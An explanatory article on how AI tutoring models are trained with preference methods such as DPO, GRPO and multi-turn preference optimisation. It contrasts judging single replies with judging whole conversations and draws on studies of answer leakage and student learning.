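# Training AI tutors on whole conversations instead of single replies

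## How a tutoring model is trained, and how a conversation differs from a reply

An AI tutor is a large language model that teaches a student through written conversation. The model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and training adjusts the probability of each next token. Most research so far has focused on mathematics. The student has a problem to solve, and the tutor and student exchange messages until the student can solve it or the conversation reaches its limit. A prompt alone can make a general-purpose chatbot act as a tutor, but it tends to give away solutions because its developers trained it to answer questions. Researchers therefore train models further, specifically to teach.

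Most of this further training works on one reply at a time, meaning a single message from the tutor. Newer work trains on whole dialogues, because a reply that looks unhelpful now may let the student work alone ten minutes later. This training needs far more practice lessons than any school could supply, so a second language model nearly always plays the student. The results therefore directly concern simulated students and have to be extrapolated to children.

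### Learning from pairs of replies

Good teaching is hard to define in a formula but easier to recognise when comparing two attempts, so preference training uses such comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model until its replies score well. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. By 2026, developers run many more training stages, but comparisons of replies remain one of them.

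In each comparison a rater reads the conversation so far and two candidate replies, y and y′, and picks one. This is a per-reply preference. Turning picks into numbers takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every reply a hidden score r and sets

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, while a reply one point ahead wins 73% of the time and a reply three points ahead wins 95%. The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs the estimated score as a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons, which amounts to making the raters' choices as probable as possible.

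The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every possible reply in one conversation would not change any of the predicted preferences. Comparisons of this kind can therefore show which reply is better at a given moment, but not whether the conversation is going well.

The third step treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability given the conversation so far. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

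average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that distance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the policy drifts toward text that the reward model scores unreliably. The policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

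The same paper shows how to do without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each reply, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranged, that solution expresses the reward through the policy:

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a constant for that conversation,

with π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The constant involves a sum over every possible reply, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. Bradley–Terry needs only differences, though, so the constant cancels, and what is left is a preference formula containing nothing but the two models' probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the raters' choices through that formula.

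Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 means the policy has to move much further from its starting point to account for the same data. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one. The formula then assigns the rater's choice a probability of 80% with β = 1, but only about 53% with β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as the reward-model method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, all tasks in which the episode ends after one output.

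### Learning from practice

DPO in this form learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for solving mathematics problems, instead uses outputs that the model generates during training. The model produces several outputs for the same question, and each is scored. Subtracting the group's mean score from an output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that output's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the group average. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable, with a limit on the size of each update and the usual penalty for drift.

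Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If six attempts had succeeded, the figures would be +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight attempts get the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. GRPO calculates its baseline from the group of attempts, while an older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate it. GRPO therefore needs much less computing power. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports using GRPO to raise a model's accuracy on a 2024 competition for strong American school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was rewarded for its final answer and format, but not for the reasoning in between.

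An output in this procedure can be a whole dialogue instead of a single reply. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, generate eight complete tutoring dialogues for each problem, give each dialogue one score at its end, and compare the eight. The training changes the probabilities of the tutor's words but not the student's. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a refinement of GRPO, points out that plain GRPO gives every step of an output the same credit. Plain GRPO therefore reinforces the tutor's best and worst questions in a successful dialogue equally.

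### One choice, or a chain of them

In ordinary preference training, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what the model just wrote. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, because the model responds to a situation with one action and then receives a reward, as a player does after pulling the lever.

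A dialogue has a different structure, because the tutor's reply affects what the student writes next. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, treat it as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty, with four ingredients:

- The state is the conversation so far.
- The action is the tutor's next reply.
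- The transition is the student's answer, which the tutor can influence and cannot fully predict. Reply and answer join the conversation, and that longer conversation is the new state.
- The reward is a score for the result. In the tutoring work it usually arrives once, when the dialogue is over.

The bandit is the special case with a single step.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This holds exactly for a simulated student if the state contains everything the student model reads, because a frozen language model has no memory outside the text it is given. A human student brings knowledge and misconceptions that the conversation shows only in part. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, model this by adding the student's knowledge to the state and hiding it from the tutor, which makes the process "partially observable".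 The tutor's questions then serve both to find out what the student misunderstands and to correct it.

A task can have many turns without being a decision process in this sense. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates static evaluation from interactive tasks. In static evaluation, a model continues a recorded conversation, and its replies can't change any later turn. A tutor trained or tested this way may process thousands of long dialogues without ever receiving a student's response to its own reply.

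Value is the central quantity in a decision process. The value of a state is the expected final result, averaged over everything the tutor might write next under its current policy and everything the student might answer. The value of a reply is the expected final result after the tutor sends it. A reply's advantage is its value minus the value of the state in which the tutor sent it.

For example, a student trying to solve 3(x − 4) = 18 writes 3x − 4 = 18, multiplying the x by 3 but forgetting to multiply the 4. The tutor replies three times during the dialogue. The final result is the student's solve rate (the share of sampled attempts that reach the correct answer) on a new equation, 5(x − 2) = 20, without help. The probabilities in this example are invented.

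At the start, the policy splits evenly between two replies. One states the corrected line, 3x − 12 = 18, and the other asks what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies. After the correction, the student nearly always finishes the original problem, and later solves the fresh one 34% of the time. After the question, the student spots the slip with probability 0.6, and the expected result from there is 0.80. With probability 0.4, the student says that the 3 belongs to the x alone, and the expected result is 0.40. The expected result after the question is therefore 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.64. The expected result from the opening state is 0.49, the average of 0.64 and 0.34, so the question has an advantage of +0.15 and the correction has one of −0.15.

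Now suppose the tutor asks its question and the student happens to give the wrong answer. The value falls to 0.40, lower than at the start, even though the tutor picked the better reply. In its second reply, the tutor suggests trying x = 5 in both 3(x − 4) and 3x − 4. The student gets 3 and 11 and realises the two expressions can't be equal, and the value rises to 0.70. In its third reply, the tutor asks the student to rewrite the line and finish without help. The student writes 3x − 12 = 18, then x = 10, and the value rises to 0.75.

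If the student is a language model, researchers can give it the fresh equation sixteen times from this point in the conversation and count, say, twelve correct solutions. They can also go back to the first turn and continue from the other reply. A child takes the test once and can't return to an earlier point in the conversation. This difference explains much of the appeal of simulated students and much of the doubt about them.

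Per-reply preferences could still work in this setting if raters compared the two opening replies by their values, 0.64 and 0.34. They would then choose correctly, and a policy trained on enough of their choices would improve. But both values depend on turns that nobody has written yet. Shani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks for more details instead of answering at once. A rater can hardly tell whether asking was better without seeing how the user answers and what the chatbot does with that answer.

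### How much help is too much

The question did better than the correction in the invented numbers, and a similar preference appears throughout the literature on AI tutors. The vocabulary for it comes from education research, and the oldest term is scaffolding. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the metaphor to describe how an adult helps a small child build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The adult does what the child can't do yet, the child still does most of the work, and the adult helps less as the child improves. AI papers use the word more loosely. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use it to mean actively engaging the student with questions, hints and nudges. Their definition keeps the student's share of the work but leaves out the gradual withdrawal of help.

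Answer leakage is the tutor giving away the solution, for example by stating "x = 10". Macina and colleagues also count replies that leave only a trivial step, so whether a reply leaks the answer can depend on the student. If the tutor expands the bracket and writes 3x − 12 = 18, two steps remain. Those steps are real work for a beginner, but trivial for a student whose only difficulty was the bracket. A judge model (a language model prompted to rate or accept dialogues) has to decide from the transcript which case applies.

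A tutor that gives too little help leaves the student stuck, and one that gives too much does the student's work, so the student learns little. The education researchers Koedinger and Aleven named this trade-off the assistance dilemma in 2007. They were writing about software tutors that gave step-by-step feedback and hints, well before language models could hold a conversation, and they left open how much help is right for which students.

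Language models fall at different points on this trade-off. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had existing models tutor a simulated student on 500 mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, the student's solve rate rose by 38.7 percentage points, but the tutor leaked the solution in 61% of dialogues. With LearnLM 2.0 Flash, which Google built for teaching, the solve rate rose by only 4.3 points, and the tutor leaked the solution in 0.9% of dialogues. Some of Qwen's larger gain may reflect copying rather than learning, because the student was answering the same problem with the conversation still in view. LearnLM doesn't resolve the dilemma either, since it rarely leaked answers but also helped very little. These figures don't show which balance is best for human students.

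### Two demands in one phrase

Researchers who want to train on "preferences over whole conversations" may want either of two things. The first is that, of two finished dialogues, the tutor should produce the one that a good judge prefers or that leaves the student more capable. Formally, this is a requirement on the expected result at the end of the dialogue. The second is that good behaviour should last. A tutor that asks patient questions for ten turns should still be doing so at turn thirty, when the student has begged for the answer four times. This requirement applies to every reply, so a tutor can break it in some dialogues and still score well on average.

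Teaching well doesn't guarantee that a tutor never gives away an answer, or vice versa. A tutor might teach the bracket rule very well, then give away the answer to the last exercise. A judge comparing finished dialogues could still reasonably prefer that conversation to a dull one with no lapse. Another tutor might go forty turns without giving away an answer while the student learns nothing.

The second demand is harder to meet in longer conversations. If a tutor leaks in 2% of its replies, independently each time, about 90% of five-reply dialogues contain no leak, but only about 55% of thirty-reply dialogues do. The assumption of independence is probably optimistic, because a frustrated student pushes harder as time goes on, and Li and colleagues list accumulating errors and drift from the context among the known problems of long conversations.

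A reward can include part of the second demand in the first by failing any dialogue that contains a leak, which is roughly what Macina and colleagues do. But this penalizes only leaks that occur within the length of the practice dialogues. Macina and colleagues cap theirs at 22 turns, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues at 16, counting the student's messages as well as the tutor's. A real homework session can easily run longer.

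## What ratings of single replies miss

Per-reply training relies on raters to judge a reply before the student has answered it. This is hard even for a rater who knows a lot about teaching, as an example with invented probabilities shows.

A student adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the top numbers and then the bottom ones, and gets 2/5. The tutor could explain how to write both fractions in sixths and give the answer, 5/6. Or it could ask whether 2/5 is more or less than the 1/2 the student started with.

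If the tutor tells, the student's next message is correct with probability 0.95, because the student can mostly just copy. A week later, on a different sum and without help, the student succeeds with probability 0.30. If the tutor asks, the next message is correct with probability only 0.40, and the later result depends on what the tutor does next. A good follow-up builds on the student's answer, right or wrong, until the student sees that adding something to 1/2 can't give less than 1/2. The student then passes the later test with probability 0.70. A bad follow-up, such as repeating the question until the student loses patience, lowers this to 0.20.

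Call the probability of a good follow-up q. On the later test, asking is then worth

0.70q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.50q.

Telling is worth 0.30, so asking is the better reply only when q is greater than 0.2.

A rater who judges replies by the student's next message will prefer telling, 0.95 to 0.40, and a rater who believes that good tutors ask questions will prefer asking. Neither preference depends on q, how often the tutor follows up well. But asking is worth 0.65 if the tutor follows up well nine times in ten and only 0.25 if it does so one time in ten, so preferring to ask is right for the first tutor and wrong for the second. Both tutors ask the same question, word for word, and differ only in the policy that writes their later replies.

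This traps a weak tutor. When q is 0.1, telling is better, and training on the later test would correctly push the tutor toward telling. But a tutor that always tells gets no practice at following up, so q stays at 0.1 and the tutor never learns the better strategy. To avoid this, training has to improve the question and the follow-up together.

### Four faults in per-reply comparisons

In an experiment by Shani and colleagues, feedback on whole conversations worked better than feedback on single replies, and they suggest three reasons why. A fourth problem comes from training on a fixed set of recorded conversations.

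The rater can't see how the rest of the conversation will go, and so can't know q. Experience with human tutors helps only a little, because a language model may follow up much worse than a teacher would. Shani and colleagues warn that labels on intermediate replies can be biased as well as noisy. Hiring more raters reduces the noise but doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for the reply that looks more helpful. Researchers can play each option out to the end with a simulated student (a rollout), but this takes far more computation per comparison.

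Value estimates also become outdated. Suppose researchers run those rollouts using a tutor with q = 0.1 and correctly record that telling is better than asking, 0.30 against 0.25. Training on other dialogues then raises q to 0.6 and the value of asking to 0.50, but the old label still pushes the tutor toward telling. The opposite error can occur when an expert tutor supplies the labels, which may favor opening questions that a weaker model can't follow up.

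Raters also compare only replies that continue the same conversation. Suppose a tutor can open by telling or by asking. After telling, the two candidates for its next reply lead to scores of 0.35 and 0.28 on the later test, while after asking, they lead to 0.70 and 0.60. The worse reply after asking beats the better reply after telling, but no pair contains both. A reward model could therefore fit all these comparisons perfectly and still score the two conversations as equally good. Comparing the opening turns could supply the missing information, but only if the rater knew how each conversation would end.

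Finally, as a tutor improves, its conversations look less like the fixed data it was trained on. Suppose the data are 1,000 recorded dialogues from a tutor that opens with a question 10% of the time, and the student answers that question wrongly with probability 0.6. Only about 60 dialogues then show how the tutor responds to a wrong answer. If training produces a new tutor that opens with a question 90% of the time, it will face a wrong answer in about 540 of every 1,000 dialogues, after learning from only the older tutor's 60 attempts.

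### Preferences without human raters

Per-reply methods have still produced large measured improvements at low cost. *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) built its comparisons without human raters. GPT-4 wrote both sides of 1,738 conversations, which averaged about eight rounds each. The conversations were about biology, while the field mostly studies mathematics.

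Every tutor reply in these conversations has three labels: how the tutor judges the student's last answer, what kind of action the tutor takes (such as giving a hint or the solution), and whether the current sub-problem is finished. Sonkar and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on 600 of the conversations to produce replies and labels in the same format. GPT-4 and the small model then each replied to the same partial conversation. If any of the labels differed, the researchers added GPT-4's reply to the dataset as preferred and the small model's as rejected. This method treats GPT-4 as right in every disagreement.

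After preference training with DPO, the share of labels counted as correct, meaning that they matched GPT-4's, rose from 64% to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65% to 74% for Mistral 7B. A full cycle of fine-tuning, data generation, preference training and testing took about 18 GPU-hours, which is well within a university laboratory's budget. But a model can classify a student's answer correctly and label its next reply a hint, then write a poor hint. The study also didn't test any students, real or simulated.

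Sonkar and colleagues also checked whether the improvement lasts through a conversation. The fine-tuned Llama fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth round, while the preference-trained versions stayed at around 75%. This is useful evidence that preference training helps a model cope with longer inputs, but weaker evidence about long tutoring sessions. GPT-4 had written the seven earlier rounds, so the model didn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

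Another of their measurements suggests that training on preferences caused less than half of the model's shift away from giving solutions. A text's perplexity is lower when the model assigns it a higher probability. For the original Llama, hints and outright solutions were about equally probable, with perplexities of 2.02 and 2.04. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples changed these to 1.77 for hints and 2.44 for solutions. DPO, the first stage to use comparisons, then changed them to 1.70 and 2.45.

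### Looking one message ahead

In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) consider the student's response when comparing tutor replies, but only for one message. They start from MathDial, a dataset in which crowd workers tutor a student played by GPT-3.5. For each tutor turn, they gather four candidate replies: the crowd worker's own, one from GPT-4o with detailed instructions on good tutoring, and one each from two smaller Llama models with a generic prompt. The weaker models supply bad examples, because DPO trains on both good and bad replies.

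Each candidate gets two scores. A separate model called LLMKT, which estimates what the student knows from the dialogue so far, predicts the probability y that the student's next answer will be correct. On MathDial, if one picks a turn that the student got right and a turn that the student got wrong, LLMKT gives the right one the higher probability 76% of the time. GPT-4o supplies the other score. It checks the reply against a teaching rubric with six items, including whether the reply finds the mistake and whether it withholds the final answer, and then gives an overall mark from 1 to 10. Scarlatos and colleagues rescale this mark to a number r between 0 and 1 and combine the two:

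s = λy + (1 − λ)r, with λ = 0.5.

Two candidates formed a preference pair if their combined scores differed by more than 0.1. This produced 9,662 training pairs. The team first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies and then applied DPO with β = 0.1.

In the fraction example, the next-message score y is 0.95 for telling and 0.40 for asking. The formula records asking as the better reply only if its rubric score is more than 0.75 higher than telling's, which is three quarters of the whole scale. If asking's rubric score is less than 0.35 higher, the formula records telling as better, and in between it records nothing. Neither y nor the rubric score includes q.

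On 3,101 tutor turns from held-out dialogues, the trained model's replies had an average predicted correctness of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its rubric score was 9.37 out of 10, almost equal to GPT-4o's 9.40. This is a strong result for an 8-billion-parameter model that a school could run on its own hardware. However, LLMKT was used both to choose the training pairs and to measure the improvement, so some of the gain may come from patterns in the replies that LLMKT scores too highly.

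One example shows how the DPO-trained tutor gets its higher score. A student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o explains that half a dozen costs $25, works out the $5 profit, and asks the student to recalculate the total. LLMKT predicts a 59% chance that the student will answer correctly. The DPO-trained tutor instead asks for the cost of half a dozen and adds, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which raises the predicted chance of a correct answer to 84%.

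This may be good teaching, because the student was stuck and the smaller step helps them make progress. But y is the probability of a correct answer to whatever task the tutor sets, so a tutor can raise it by setting easier tasks. Scarlatos and colleagues report that their model raised predicted correctness mainly by posing smaller, concrete tasks, though most of these were more involved than simple arithmetic. The rubric discourages trivial questions, but no part of the score measures whether the student can solve the whole problem alone after a series of easy ones.

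Two university students compared replies at 50 points in ten dialogues, ranking three candidates by how likely each was to get a correct answer. On average, they preferred the trained model, which had a mean rank of 1.75, against 2.13 for GPT-4o and 2.12 for the human tutors. But the two raters' rankings barely agreed, with a Kendall correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that many of the candidates were nearly tied. Even so, if two people who have read the whole conversation can't agree on what will happen one message later, they seem unlikely to predict how a student will do on a test the following week.

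### A reward model for correcting mistakes

A reward model trained on judgements like these can score new replies. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained one in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, using MRBench, a collection of 192 dialogues in which a student has made a mistake. Each dialogue comes with eight or nine alternative tutor replies, which annotators had already labelled on eight dimensions, such as whether the reply locates the mistake and whether it reveals the answer.

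Four people with at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing compared pairs of replies and then agreed on an order of priorities: factual accuracy, identifying the mistake, guiding the student step by step, addressing the core misunderstanding, not revealing the final answer, and clarity. Their comparisons became a test set of 414 pairs. The training pairs were produced automatically, 2,979 from a weighted sum of the existing MRBench labels and thousands more by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to improve or worsen a reply in a particular respect.

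The best model has half a billion parameters and picked the same reply as the human annotators in 74% of pairs. A general-purpose reward model sixteen times as large did so in 64%. The 74% may be slightly inflated, since Petukhova and Kochmar tried many mixtures of training data and compared them on the same 414 pairs. Two larger models trained on the same winning mixtures reached only 68–70%. Still, a small specialised reward model seems at least competitive with much bigger general ones, and it takes little compute to run on every reply during training.

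The annotators also had to choose between replies without seeing what came next. In one dialogue, the tutor asks for 6 times 9 + 2 and the student answers 99. One candidate reply explains that multiplication comes before addition and suggests trying again. Another says, "Great try! What was your first step?" The explanation has the higher weighted sum of labels, 4.55 to 3.30, but the annotators preferred the question. They may be right, because asking for the first step would show where the 99 came from, and a good tutor could use that. But asking would not help if the tutor then gave the same explanation one turn later.

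A rating of a single reply can take account of everything that has happened in the conversation so far, and misses only what comes afterwards. For example, Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators agreed that a tutor should normally withhold the solution, but that giving it is better once hints have clearly failed. A reward model that reads the full conversation so far can learn to make the same kind of judgement.

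### What the simpler method gains

The most recent work on single replies shows why developers keep using them. For *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) made 29,390 pairs for DPO by having GPT-5 write a good reply to a student's wrong solution and GPT-4.1 worsen it in one of five respects, such as factual accuracy or revealing the answer. Because each pair isolates one fault, the researchers could read the data and correct it. They found that many replies meant to be less clear were only paraphrases, so they halved the weight of those pairs. Their best model also kept copying wrong numbers from the problem or the student's work. They made 20,000 more pairs by altering numbers in good replies and ran DPO again, after which the share of replies that GPT-5 judged factually correct rose from 60% to 70%.

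A single score at the end of a dialogue doesn't allow repairs this precise. The paper's comparison with the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained on whole dialogues gives this some support. When neither model had the correct solution, GPT-5 judged 48% of the per-reply model's responses factually correct, against 40% for the dialogue-trained model. The two started from different base models, so the training method may not explain the gap, and both were far behind GPT-5's own 96%. But when a tutor gets facts wrong in half its replies, planning ahead won't fix those errors, and comparing single replies is a direct way to work on them.

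Ten annotators preferred the final 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-5 in 54% of comparisons, most often because GPT-5 gave away the answer. They preferred it to the version from before DPO in only 35%. They could rate two replies as equally good or equally poor, so the 35% doesn't mean they liked the earlier version more, but it is weak evidence that DPO helped. Petukhova and colleagues say they measured the quality of replies, not learning. Their preference pairs come from conversations with only one student message, the wrong solution, so the pairs can improve the tutor's first reply to a mistake but contain no examples of following it up.

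Per-reply training is also more stable than training on live dialogues. The pairs stay fixed during training, so a team can repeat a run with one setting changed and see what that setting did. Training doesn't require a simulated student. Each training signal applies to one known reply, so the team doesn't have to work out which of ten replies caused a good result. These advantages come from treating each reply as a separate, single-step problem, which also causes the four faults.

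### Better practice, worse exam

The tell-or-ask example assumed that a student can do well with help and badly without it later. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found this in a large experiment that gave high school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 during mathematics lessons. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

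Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. The idea behind each exam problem closely matched that of a practice problem, so the exam tested near transfer (success on a new problem with the same solution structure). Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

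The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others used "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used "GPT Tutor", whose prompt contained the correct solution, common mistakes listed by teachers, and instructions to give hints without the full answer. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the groups should have been comparable at the start. The researchers left honours classes, which the school fills differently, out of the main analysis.

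The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.137 higher (+48%) | 0.054 lower (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.361 higher (+127%) | 0.004 lower (no clear difference) |

A comparison based on practice results would have favored GPT Base over the textbook, but students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam. The estimate of this harm is fairly imprecise, but its 95% interval, about 0.01 to 0.10 points, excludes zero.

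Copying is the most likely explanation. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used it did worse on the practice problems it tended to get wrong. If they had studied its solutions and learned the wrong method, its reasoning mistakes should have carried over to the matching exam problems, but they did not clearly do so. Its arithmetic mistakes, which high school students should be able to catch, hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning mistakes. The most common request to GPT Base was for the answer, which is also consistent with copying.

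The students did not notice the harm either. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't. A student's rating at the end of a session would therefore be a poor substitute for a post-test.

GPT Tutor's results suggest that good tutoring takes more than withholding answers. Its instructions largely prevented the harm, and students had longer and more substantial conversations with it. Yet after more than doubling their practice scores, they did no better on the exam than classmates who had worked from a textbook. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.02, so a sizeable benefit is unlikely.

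Bastani and colleagues changed the tutor's prompt, not its training, and used a model from 2023. Their exam came right after practice, so it gives little evidence of what students remembered a month later. The experiment doesn't directly test per-reply training, but it shows that real students' success with help can be a misleading guide to what they can do alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, adds similar evidence. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes it as part of a growing body of research on students using AI to skip the thinking that produces learning.

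## Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

A judge who compares finished dialogues can see how well the tutor follows up instead of having to guess. To collect a conversation-level preference, researchers fix the topic or problem, the student, and any instructions to the tutor. They then generate two complete conversations from that starting point, using two different tutors or running one tutor twice. A judge reads both conversations and picks the better one.

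The two dialogues share only their starting point. If one tutor opens with a question and the other with an explanation, the student will respond differently, and the rest of the conversations will differ too. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, instead sends the same user message to both models at every turn. Google's LearnLM team, which adapts Gemini models for teaching, argues in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) that this design can't show how each model would lead a student through a full lesson.

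Comparing two whole conversations takes a lot of reading and yields little information. With ten tutor replies per dialogue, the judge reads twenty replies and returns a single choice, which doesn't show which replies mattered. If the judge prefers the dialogue in which the tutor asked whether 2/5 is more than 1/2, the reason could be that question, the follow-up, or a student who happened to answer well. A training method needs many comparisons to tell these explanations apart.

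### How Google judges its tutors, and how it trains them

Google has compared tutoring conversations this way since at least July 2024. For *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), raters compared pairs of conversations from the same scenario, one with Google's LearnLM-Tutor and one with a Gemini 1.0 model prompted to teach. They answered five questions, such as which tutor better helped the student, and significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four.

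The team's next report, *LearnLM* (2024), describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers wrote 49 scenarios, each with a learning goal, a student personality, an opening message and instructions for the tutor. In one, a student pastes in a Python program that miscounts letters and wants a quick fix. Experienced human tutors played the student with two systems in random order, without knowing which was which. Each conversation ran for at least ten messages. About three other experts then read each pair of transcripts and rated their preference on a seven-point scale.

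Comparing whole conversations is slow. The average transcript lengths imply that an expert read more than 3,000 words of tutor text for each judgment. Every pair included LearnLM, and the experts preferred it by an average strength of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative about training, because LearnLM is that model with teaching data added.

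Google used these verdicts on whole conversations to evaluate LearnLM, but trained it on single replies. Raters labelled the model's replies one turn at a time, by how well each followed the scenario's teaching instructions, and the team fitted a reward model to those labels. *EduDial* (2025), a large collection of teaching dialogues, has a similar split. Its 13,700 training dialogues average 11 rounds, but its 20,550 preference pairs each consist of one instruction, a chosen response and a rejected one, all within 1,000 tokens.

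Verdicts on whole conversations also depend on who gives them. In the 2025 arena, 189 educators played students in 1,333 pairs of conversations, and 206 experts reviewed the transcripts. The role-players rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goal, but the experts ranked Gemini first. One role-player wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a bad tutor. The 2024 comparison showed a similar gap, with role-players having no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

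A tutor trained to please the person in the conversation would therefore probably differ from one trained to please an observer. The observers seem the better guide because the Turkish students judged their own learning so badly. However, neither group in Google's comparisons took a test.

### Three teaching styles in a circle

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which Shani and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a tutor directly on conversation-level preferences. It starts from P(x ≻ x′), the probability that the judge prefers finished dialogue x to finished dialogue x′ when both began from the same point. P(x ≻ x′) and P(x′ ≻ x) must add up to one, so if x beats x′ 70% of the time, x′ beats x 30% of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, MTPO doesn't also assume that each dialogue has a hidden score.

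That assumption can fail even when every rater is consistent. Imagine three tutors: one explains, one asks questions, and one shows worked examples. Of the raters, 60% have firm views, and they fall into three equal groups:

- explaining is best, then questions, then examples;
- questions are best, then examples, then explaining;
- examples are best, then explaining, then questions.

The other 40% of raters pick at random. Two of the three groups put explaining above questions, so explaining beats questions with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.60. By the same arithmetic, questions beat examples and examples beat explaining, each with probability 0.60.

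No set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce these win rates. Under that model, a 60% win rate means a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Explaining would score 0.41 above questions, and questions 0.41 above examples. Explaining would then score about 0.81 above examples and beat them 69% of the time, but it beats them only 40% of the time.

What a reward model learns from such data depends on which pairs the researchers collected. With equal numbers of all three pairings, the best fit gives all three styles the same score, so training has no basis for favoring any of them. If the data contain no comparisons of explaining with worked examples, explaining gets the highest score. Training then pushes the tutor toward explaining all the time, even though explaining loses to worked examples in 60% of comparisons.

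Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, write that preferences averaged over a population usually contain such cycles, and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) cites recent studies that found them in human preferences. Both papers are about language models in general, and it is much less clear whether the preferences of people or models judging tutoring form cycles often enough to matter.

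### A tutor that no other tutor beats

If there may be no score to maximise, training needs another target. Shani and colleagues extend the comparison from dialogues to policies: P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a dialogue produced by policy π beats one produced by π′, averaged over everything that the tutors and the student might write. They then look for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π ≻ π′).

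This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two tutors teach the same student separately and the judge picks a winner. Neither side has an advantage, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

In the three-style example, the equilibrium is to choose each style with probability one third. Against a tutor that always explains, this policy wins (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.60)/3 = 50% of the time, and the same holds against the other two styles. Any other mixture wins less than half the time against at least one style. For example, a tutor that explains half the time and asks questions half the time wins only 45% of the time against one that always explains.

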